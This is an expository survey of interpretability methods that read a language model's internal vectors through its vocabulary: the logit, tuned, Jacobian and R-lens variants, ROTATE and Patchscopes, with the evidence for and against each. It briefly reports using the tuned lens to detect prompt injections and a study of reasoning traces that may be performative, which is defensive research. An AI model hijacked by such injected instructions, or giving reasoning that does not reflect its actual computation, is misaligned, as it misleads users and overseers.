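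Even where the top tokens look sensible, the lens can favour certain words whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the average final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. A change in a word's probability from one layer to the next may therefore come from this bias in the lens.

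They suggest several causes. Modules may add vectors whose average is far from zero, and later layers may rely on that average as a constant, but the lens leaves it out. A few entries of the stream can also vary enormously in some layers but not others. Even without those entries, the stream's statistics gradually change with depth, and they often change sharply at the last layer. The tuned and Jacobian lenses, which the next section covers, are meant to correct for such differences.

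Newer models can be harder to read with the logit lens than GPT-2 Small. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones, which is zero when the two are identical. Averaged over layers, it was 5.0 for GPT-2 Small, 8.4 for Qwen-3-1.7B, 10.5 for Gemma-3-1B and 19.3 for Gemma-3-270M.

A vector can also matter without a readable projection. *Weight Patching* (2026) projected task vectors, which represent an instruction inside the model, at many layers of three Llama models. The top tokens revealed only a little about the instructions, although the paper's other experiments used the same vectors as a reliable sign that the model was following the instruction.

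Sometimes the tokens are readable but ambiguous. If "bug" tops the list, the vector might concern software or insects. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) addresses this by training a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors. The autoencoder splits each token's score into contributions from features it shares with other tokens. When Qwen3.5-2B was given a sentence about a programmer who "reproduced the crash and filed a", the leading features concerned software defects.

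### Rotating a neuron's weights

The top tokens of a polysemantic neuron can mix several topics, and a list of 30 may show only the strongest. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced ROTATE to separate the topics without running the model on any text. It uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest:

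$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $z$ holds the scores of all $V$ tokens, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If half the tokens score 1 and half score 0, the kurtosis is 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one token in a hundred scores 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 98. A vector that promotes a single topic should have a high kurtosis, as in the last case. The researchers checked this on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The typical such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 to 95 per cent of random neurons from the same layers.

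For a neuron's weight vector $w$, ROTATE works as follows.

1. It looks for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises $-\lambda \log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$. The first term rewards a sharply peaked list of tokens, the rest penalises moving away from $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.
2. It masks the tokens that stand out most in the result, so that the next search has to find something else.
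3. It repeats the search, 50 times in the main experiments.

Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. A rotation can turn $w$ into any vector of the same length, so only the penalty keeps a channel related to the neuron. The method could therefore find readable directions that have little to do with what the neuron does.

The researchers checked this by having a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and from texts that activated it, then write some texts that fitted the description and some that did not. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. They tested 100 neurons in each of four layers and compared ROTATE with features from sparse autoencoders.

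| Share of channels or features that passed | ROTATE | Better autoencoder method | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top tokens of the plain projection and masked them, did no better than chance on Gemma, so cutting a mixed list into pieces is not enough to separate the topics. But around half of ROTATE's channels also failed in three of the four layers.

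Removing one channel from a neuron's input weights moved its activation towards zero on the texts that best matched that channel, and barely changed it on others. This follows partly from arithmetic, because the researchers had assigned each text to the channel that had the largest dot product with its stream. In a more independent test, they inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt that makes the model put a vector into words. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent in the model's answers, while removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 per cent more frequent.

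Combining the channels also gave better descriptions of whole neurons. A language model judged ROTATE's descriptions against ones based on the texts that activated each neuron most. ROTATE's descriptions won 63 to 69 per cent of the comparisons on texts that activated the neuron less strongly (those ranked 100 to 500). On the strongest activations, they nearly tied with descriptions from a method that combined activating texts with the plain projection.

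### Adding the effects of later layers

ROTATE still reads its channels straight through the unembedding matrix, so it leaves out indirect effects. Lee and colleagues include them by letting each later module react to the vector before they project it:

$$W_U\Big[\prod_{k>\ell}(I + J_k)\Big]v$$

The matrix $J_k$ is the Jacobian of module $k$, which gives its first-order response to a small change in its input. Keeping only $I$ for every module gives the plain projection. In the earlier example with two attention heads, the first head writes (2, 1), which favours A over B by 3 to 2. The second head, which turns $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$, adds (−1, 2), so the total, (1, 3), favours A by 4 to 1.

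Query Lens applies this to the learned features of sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. A second version works backwards from the vector a feature uses to read the stream and finds which input tokens would activate that feature.

Lee and colleagues scored both versions against the model's behaviour. For outputs, they forced a feature to be active after 100 neutral phrases, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking. For inputs, they collected the tokens that activated the feature most strongly in real sentences. The table shows the percentage of these tokens that each method included in its own top 25.

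| Model | Outputs, plain projection | Outputs, Query Lens | Inputs, plain projection | Inputs, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1 | 10.6 | 0.7 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 21.7 |

The improvement is large for inputs but modest for outputs, and the confidence intervals overlap in the last two rows. Even in the best case, Query Lens missed about 85 per cent of the tokens that the feature promoted most. A language model rated the lists from Query Lens as more coherent than those from the plain projection (for Qwen, 7.0 against 5.1 out of 10), but a coherent list can still be wrong.

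The results behind this average differ between layers. In Gemma-3-1B, with a smaller autoencoder, the output score rose from 1.0 to 4.6 per cent at layer 7 but fell from 18.3 to 15.6 per cent at layer 22. Lee and colleagues explain that the Jacobians vary with context, and that this variation builds up when the method multiplies many of them together. Near the output there is little indirect effect to capture, so the added noise makes the list worse. A version that lets each later module respond to the original vector, but not to the other modules' responses, had less variation and did at least as well as the full product at all four layers they tested.

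Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, use the same idea to read a model's weights. They average the Jacobians over a set of prompts and apply the average to the columns of attention and MLP matrices. In 98 per cent of cases across nine models, the result correctly predicted whether a small change would raise or lower a token's logit. This supports the method for small changes, but a column's top tokens don't always share a clear theme. In Mistral-7B, one MLP column's top tokens included "terrain", "slope" and "landscape", while another's included an ampersand, "display", "entertainment" and "Choice".

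## Can a fitted lens read the layers where direct projection fails?

A fitted lens can read many of the middle layers where the logit lens produces unrelated words, though the earliest layers remain the hardest to read. What it reveals depends on how researchers fit it. The tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction from an intermediate layer. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation tends to make the model output, now or later, and is better at revealing intermediate steps.

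*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) puts the published linear lenses into a common form. For the residual stream, it is

$$\text{lens}(x_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)\big),$$

with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer.

| Lens | Matrix $A_\ell$ | Constant $b_\ell$ | Fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity | Zero | None |
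| Tuned lens | Learned | Learned | Training to match the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivative of later final streams | Zero | Averaging over prompts |

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix two of the problems they had found with direct projection. The constant $b_\ell$ approximates the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts layer $\ell$'s coordinates into the final layer's. In the earlier example, a layer rotated the stream from (3, 1) to (1, −3), and the logit lens put token B ahead by 3. A matrix that turns $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$ undoes the rotation, so token A leads by 1 again.

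To fit the lens, they leave the model unchanged and train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_w p_w \log\frac{p_w}{q_{\ell,w}},$$

averaged over many texts. Here $p$ is the model's final prediction and $q_\ell$ is the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction, even where it is wrong, so the training doesn't reward the lens for knowing more about the next word than the model does. Fitting every layer took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

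The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and it was much less biased towards particular words. On one passage, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with little loss of accuracy.

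A trained lens might rely on information that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output, then erased each one from the model's stream. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model.

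They also used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a prompt to hijack the model. They recorded how the answer probabilities changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B and looked for unusual patterns. This separated normal prompts from attacks almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a simpler method that used only the middle layer's activations did about as well or better on eight of the nine, so detecting attacks on those tasks did not require the lens.

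### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed fitting the matrix in a different way. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from what happens when we slightly change the stream at position $t$ in layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at $t$ and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian lens averages the derivatives that describe these effects:

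$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(x_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell\,x_\ell)\big)$$

If the later layers added nothing, every derivative at the same position would be the identity matrix. The logit lens assumes this, since it is the formula with $J_\ell$ set to the identity.

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. A derivative from a single prompt would mix a vector's general effect on the model's output with its effect in that particular prompt. Suppose the stream at some layer is (2, 1), and a later head that reads $(x, y)$ and adds $(-y, x)$ attends to it in half of all prompts. Where the head is active, the final stream is (1, 3) and A leads B by 3. Where it isn't, the stream stays at (2, 1) and A leads by 1. The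 average matrix gives (1.5, 2) and a lead of 2, which is the correct average but doesn't match the lead in any single prompt.

Including later positions lets the lens detect words that the model isn't about to output. At the last token of "Michael Jordan", "basketball" is an unlikely next word, but the model may well have to predict it later in the text.

For each prompt, computing the matrix takes $d$ backward passes, one for each entry of the stream, and each pass covers all the layers. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an independent engineering analysis, reports that this took about 40 minutes for 100 prompts on GPT-2 Medium with a single GPU. The estimate for layer 4 had about four times the error of the one for layer 20. Accuracy may not require many prompts, however. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts in Claude Sonnet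 4.5.

For that model, their standard lens ends at the second-to-last layer because including the last sometimes added meaningless words to the readings. They also tried holding the attention weights constant, taking the median instead of the mean, and using only the same position or only later ones. None of these choices changed the results much.

In one example, Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think about evaluating $3^2 - 2$ while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top tokens included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, they changed to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

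### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets covered two-step factual questions, questions in languages other than English, passages that evoke a concept without naming it, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets and misspelt words. They used single-token concepts and looked for each one at a chosen position.

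A lens recovered a concept at $k$ if the concept was among its top $k$ tokens in any layer. The score combined the results for a range of $k$ and would be 1 if the concept always came first. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step questions and evocative passages, and substantially on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the couplets and evocative passages. In those two sets, the position examined was a line break or a full stop, where the next token reveals little about the concept.

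Because a hit in any layer counts, this score understates the Jacobian lens's advantage in the earlier layers. If "Mars" is readable through the Jacobian lens from the middle of the model onward and through the logit lens only near the end, both lenses get full credit.

To test the lenses causally, they took the two-step questions and removed the vector that each lens assigns to the intermediate concept's token from the stream. For the Jacobian lens, this vector is the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. Removing it changed the model's predictions about twice as much with the Jacobian lens as with either of the others. Part of this advantage comes from the definition of the Jacobian lens, which selects directions by their effect on the output.

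The swap test is more demanding. Take the vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ of two concepts as the columns of a matrix $V$. The amounts of each in the stream are $c = V^{+}x$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and the swap replaces the stream with

$$x' = x + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$. If the stream contains 3 of the first concept and 0.5 of the second, it afterwards contains 0.5 of the first and 3 of the second, and everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the model's answer changed to the one that followed from the new concept. In all three sizes of Claude they tested, the Jacobian lens succeeded substantially more often than the others. This is stronger evidence than the removal test, because the lens's vector for an intermediate concept is fitted to make the model say that concept,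 not the answer that follows from it.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that swapped the lens's direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, the model answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". It still continued the passage in Spanish, so the computation that kept it writing in Spanish did not depend on the direction the lens had found.

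### Predicting the output and exposing the steps

The order reverses when the lenses are compared on agreement with the model's final prediction. The tuned lens is the best at every depth, as we would expect from its training. The Jacobian lens is the worst, below even the logit lens for most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this low agreement as an advantage, because a lens that predicts the answer early can hide the steps that lead to it.

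On a two-step question whose answer is "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. It is trained to output "red" as soon as the residual stream makes that answer likely, even if the model has only computed the intermediate step, "Mars". The intermediate words sometimes appeared in the tuned lens's list, but below likely answers.

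Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and also contributed to the external commentary, describes the difference as correlation versus causation. A trained lens estimates what the final layer usually contains when the stream contains "basketball", including whatever later layers usually compute from it. The derivative measures which outputs become more likely when the stream contains slightly more "basketball" and everything else stays the same.

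Suppose two entries of the stream, $x$ and $z$, are always equal on real text, and later layers add $2x$ to a token's logit and ignore $z$. A trained lens can predict the logit perfectly with $2x$, $2z$ or $x + z$. The logit's derivative is 2 with respect to $x$ and 0 with respect to $z$, because each derivative measures the effect of changing one entry while the other stays fixed.

A fitted lens can also improve its average predictions just by learning which words are common. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was nearly the identity. Its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. So the low perplexity that Belrose and colleagues measured in early layers is not by itself evidence that those layers contain a prediction.

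The Jacobian lens's low agreement could still partly reflect noise. *Anthropic's J-lens* reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the strongest directions in the matrix $J_\ell$ amplified their inputs about ten times as much as the residual path did and favoured punctuation and grammatical words over meaningful ones. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ improved agreement at every layer, raising it to 0.294 at layer 12, versus 0.275 for the logit lens. This correction also makes the lens more like the logit lens, and the analysis didn't test how it affects the recovery of intermediate concepts.

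### What does an average derivative measure?

A derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies the average derivative by the whole stream. There is no general guarantee that this gives a meaningful result. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, looked for a statistical justification. Let $y$ be the average of the final streams at the current and later positions. If the stream $x$ has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and $y$ is a smooth function of $x$, then

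$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(y, x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the linear fit with the smallest average squared error. For Gaussian streams, the Jacobian lens would therefore be the best linear estimate of the final streams to come, apart from a constant. It would still differ from the tuned lens, which is trained to match only the next-token prediction at the current position.

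When the input distribution is lopsided, the average derivative can differ greatly from the slope of the fitted line. For example, a ReLU neuron might receive an input of 3 in a quarter of cases and −1 in the rest. Its derivative is 1 at the first input and 0 at the second, so the average derivative is 0.25. Its outputs are 3 and 0, so the line through the two points, (3, 3) and (−1, 0), has a slope of 0.75.

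Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real streams are far from Gaussian, since a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The formula also treats the final streams as a function of one position's stream, but in a transformer they depend on the other positions too. A regression would attribute to $x$ the effects of whatever correlates with it at those other positions, while the derivative holds the streams there fixed.

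Yan and colleagues do not claim the match is exact. In Qwen3-8B, they estimated the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian streams, and both errors grew with distance from the output. They offer this as an explanation of why the lens fails in early layers.

Ostrow and colleagues instead ask which directions survive the averaging. An average matrix need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it, and in four open models they found that its singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches different directions) differed clearly from those of individual prompts. They show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction $v$ is a product of three factors:

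$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final streams. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect is the same at every later position, and $\rho_c$ is 1 if it is the same in every context. Both fall towards zero as the effects cancel. If a direction raises a logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the lens doesn't respond to it.

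Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to track three hidden variables that persisted for different lengths of time. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order, with the most persistent first. In larger models, the theory implies that the lens favours slowly changing information, such as the topic of a text, over information that changes from word to word, such as grammar. They also designed versions of the lens that emphasise faster changes, but tested them only in the small models.

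Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the derivatives' magnitude. When they kept only the largest 20 per cent of pairs in Qwen3-8B, the average number of places (combinations of layer and position) where an intermediate concept reached the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. Five of the six prompt sets improved. Keeping only the top 1 per cent lowered the average to 16.5, so some of the weaker pairs carry useful information.

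### Open models and the early layers

Nanda and colleagues, who had seen an advance draft, reproduced several of the results in Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. They also found that Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared where the context was ambiguous, for example after a line that could have been prose or a song. When they steered the stream away from these tokens' directions, the model became worse at working out the context. Nanda calls this finding preliminary because such steering can damage a model in other ways.

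Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and considers it more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. According to the commentary, versions of the lens limited to a single position only mildly outperform the logit lens on the recovery tests. Most of the gain on those tests comes from including later positions.

In roughly the first third of the layers of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens*, suspected that the lens was at fault, because errors can build up as the derivative passes back through many layers.

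R-lens is a Jacobian lens with a modified backward pass. It uses the fixed multipliers and other rules that RelP applies to normalisation and MLPs, but leaves attention unchanged. In mixture-of-experts models, it also holds the routing weights constant.

The result is no longer a true derivative, so it no longer describes the effect of a small change. But the lens multiplies its matrix by the whole stream, which is not a small change. As the earlier Swish example showed, a fixed multiplier reproduces a neuron's whole output exactly, while a gradient does not. This may be one reason the modified version reads the layers better.

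Blank and colleagues compared the lenses on five kinds of prompt similar to those of Gurnee and colleagues, and measured how often the concept was among the top ten tokens in each layer. R-lens did better than the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest of each type, standard and mixture-of-experts. The advantage grew with size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. These are some of their examples:

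| Token in the prompt | Concept | R-lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | Layer 4 | Never |
| "Verona" | Italy | First place around layer 5 | Below 1,000th place |

The researchers also removed the intermediate concept's direction from the residual stream on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens's directions lowered accuracy much more than removing those of the Jacobian or logit lens. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the researchers removed the directions only in the first half of the layers.

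These results are good evidence that some early layers contain readable information that the Jacobian lens misses, but they don't show that the model has already done a step of reasoning there. "Japan" at "sushi" could be a general association that the model retrieves whatever the question is, and many of R-lens's other early readings are just the current word or a related one, such as "fifth" at "fourth". In most cases the same concepts also appear in later layers, so Blank and colleagues recommend R-lens mainly for following a computation through the layers, not for checking whether a concept is present at all.

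### What a list of tokens leaves out

All these lenses can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer, "event horizon", depends on the unstated concept of a black hole. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could just as easily begin "black coffee".

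Their method, Concept Lens, uses such tokens as clues. The model expands them into candidate phrases using the original prompt. The method then runs the model on each candidate in a fixed, unrelated text, extracts a vector for the candidate, and compares that vector with the stream. On 2,400 prompts in each of five models, the right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6 per cent of cases with clues from the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent with clues from R-lens. With an earlier method that chooses from a prepared list of phrases, it did so in 21.7 per cent. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, success rose to between 80 and 99 per cent, so the main difficulty is generating that phrase. The higher score with R-lens is also evidence from a separate group that R-lens improves on the Jacobian lens.

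A list also lacks grammar. We can guess how "spider", "legs" and "eight" fit together, but we can't tell from "dog", "man" and "bite" who bit whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether lens readings show which concept fills which role, and concluded that they show what the model would report about the roles, not how it has linked the concepts internally.

Most of the stream's content lies outside these lists. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation by a positively weighted sum of up to about 25 of the lens's token vectors. This sum never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues' formula makes this less surprising, because none of its three factors depends on how much the stream varies along a direction.

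The small part does affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split the model's internal vector for each item into a small part that a few lens vectors could reproduce, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one item for another, using changes of equal size. Swapping the small part put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. Swapping with the lens's own vectors did so in 88 per cent.

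But a model can use information that never appears in the lens's readings. When Sonnet 4.5 had to supply the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it gave one, though neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the lens's top ten tokens at any position in the passage. When the model was instead asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

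## How is a vocabulary reading tested?

The best way to test a vocabulary reading is to use it to predict something the researcher hasn't looked at yet, then check whether a meaningless vector would have passed the same test. A list of sensible words is weak evidence, since people found themes even in the lists from random vectors described earlier. Themes are easier to find partly because related words tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so a vector that gives "coffee" a high score will often give "tea" one too.

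The kind of theme also matters. For the random vectors from the Wikipedia model, the only patterns Geva and colleagues recorded were groups of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary, and none concerned meaning or grammar. A list of surnames is therefore poor evidence about a vector in this model, and a list of adverbs is better. But with only ten random vectors, the test could easily have missed rarer accidental themes.

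### Agreement with a second method

Researchers often check whether a different method gives the same reading. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such method, which uses a language model to describe its own vectors.

1. Run the model on a prompt and copy the residual stream at one layer and position.
2. If another model will do the describing, convert the vector to that model's coordinates.
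3. Run the describing model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the stream at the placeholder with the copied vector and let the model continue writing.

The second prompt determines what kind of information the output contains. In one example, it was an instruction for Vicuna 13B to describe the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With vectors from the first two layers, the output described a country in the United Kingdom. With the vector from layer 5, it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with the vector from layer 6, it described Diana herself.

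Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used Patchscopes to check the logit lens. They wanted to know whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. They counted a model as committed after a reasoning step if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. Across 8,864 steps from three models and seven sets of questions, the two methods agreed on 75.6 per cent of steps at middle layers and 74.7 per cent at final layers. The lens almost never detected the answer when Patchscopes did not (0.0 and 1.5 per cent of steps). They conclude that the lens is a conservative measure whose positive results can be trusted.

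The middle-layer figures don't establish this, because a lens that never found anything could produce the same figures. The table shows two made-up breakdowns of 1,000 steps that both match the published figures.

| | Useful lens | Lens that never finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods find the answer | 500 | 0 |
| Only Patchscopes finds it | 244 | 244 |
| Only the lens finds it | 0 | 0 |
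| Neither finds it | 256 | 756 |
| Agreement | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect from two unrelated methods with the same rates of positive results, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The case in the second column is plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80 per cent of the rise in the answer's probability usually came in the last 13 per cent of the layers, so the lens may rarely have reached 0.3 halfway through the layers.

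Even a high kappa would not prove the reading correct, because the two methods are not independent. Both read the same vector, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues show that the logit lens is formally a special case of Patchscopes in which the vector goes straight into the last layer. Patchscopes can also add information. If the copied vector represents France and the second prompt is a question about its capital, the later layers may supply "Paris" even though the vector contained only "France". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a successful description may include information the vector did not hold.

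Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much of a description comes from the vector. They gave Llama 3.1 8B six kinds of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, along with the original text but no internal vectors. It answered 64 per cent correctly, compared with 38 per cent for Patchscopes. Answering such questions therefore does not require access to the model's internal state.

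They then trained a copy of the model on invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. When the original model described the trained copy's vectors, it got none of these facts right, although the trained copy had learned them. In the reverse test, a model that knew the invented facts described the vectors of a model that didn't. Patchscopes gave the "right" answer 24 to 50 per cent of the time, although a faithful description could have been right only by luck. Luck may explain much of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes got one attempt per layer. But the score of zero in the first test is hard to explain if the method simply reads what a vector contains.

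### Predicting what a vector does

A reading that names the words a vector promotes should let us predict what happens when we strengthen that vector. The swap tests of the three lenses used this idea for single concepts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to thousands of learned features and neurons in Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 Small.

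A language model wrote three short descriptions of each feature, each from a different kind of evidence. The first kind, which is the usual one, is the texts that activate the feature most. The second is the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection. The third is the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is amplified on 32 random passages.

To test a description, they amplified the feature while the model continued neutral openings such as "I think", which gave 12 short texts. They did the same for two other features chosen at random. A second language model, the judge, then used the description to pick the matching set of texts out of the three, so picking at random would succeed a third of the time. The table shows the results for Gemma-2 features in the residual stream. The last column is our estimate of how often the description helped, assuming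 that the judge picked at random whenever the description didn't help.

| Source of the description | Correct choices | Description helped |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature | 49.2% | 24% |
| Vocabulary projection | 56.5% | 35% |
| Changes in logits after amplifying | 54.9% | 32% |

Projection predicted effects better than activating texts did, and it needs only one matrix multiplication. It still failed to help for most features and did worst in early layers, as we would expect from a method that ignores later modules. Combining all three sources raised the score to about 66 per cent.

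The ranking reversed when the task was to predict which texts would activate a feature. For MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, descriptions from activating texts passed this test 85.6 per cent of the time and descriptions from projection 71.2 per cent, where chance is about half. The two kinds of description can differ even when both are right. One feature was active in texts about business competition and promoted words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests and judged only 41 per cent of the pairs to be similar.

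This test is easier than it may seem because two random features usually concern unrelated topics, so a description only has to get the topic roughly right. A harder version would use alternative features with similar top tokens. Amplifying a feature to unusually high values may also cause effects that it never has on ordinary text.

Projection can also suggest texts that might activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that a public catalogue listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its dataset had activated them. They wrote about 1,600 prompts for each feature, based on the tokens found by projection and amplification. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of the features activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9 per cent in MLP layers. With so many prompts per feature, some features might have activated by chance, so we would need to test the same number of prompts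 made from random tokens to know how much the readings helped.

### When the reading is empty

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. To make one for "name the capital", Nadaf averaged the stream at the last token over 15 prompts that included worked examples, then subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. The experiment covered 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or plurals, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

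For each task and model, Nadaf tested whether steering the model by adding the vector made it answer correctly more than 10 per cent of the time. The second test was whether, without the vector, the logit lens at its best layer had the answer among its top ten tokens more than 10 per cent of the time. Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens showed the answer but steering failed, but it was more common for steering to work when the lens didn't show the answer.

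| | Lens finds the answer | Lens does not |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

The most striking case was naming capitals in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88 per cent accuracy, but the capital was among the lens's top ten tokens in at most 5.6 per cent of cases at any layer.

The function vectors themselves were just as hard to read. Some vectors produced the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, yet their top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aday". Depending on the model, an average of 0.3 to 3.5 per cent of the top tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors work as instructions instead of pointing to answers. This is plausible, since the same vector has to work for both France and Japan, and an instruction to name a country's capital need not resemble any capital's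 name.

The comparison between steering and the lens is less convincing, because the lens was applied to runs without the function vector, in which the model may not have been about to name a capital. The lens did best on capitals at layer 32, the last layer, where it shows the model's own next-token prediction. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, steering raised the lens's success at naming the colours of objects from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent, so in that case the lens could read the answer once the model was doing the task.

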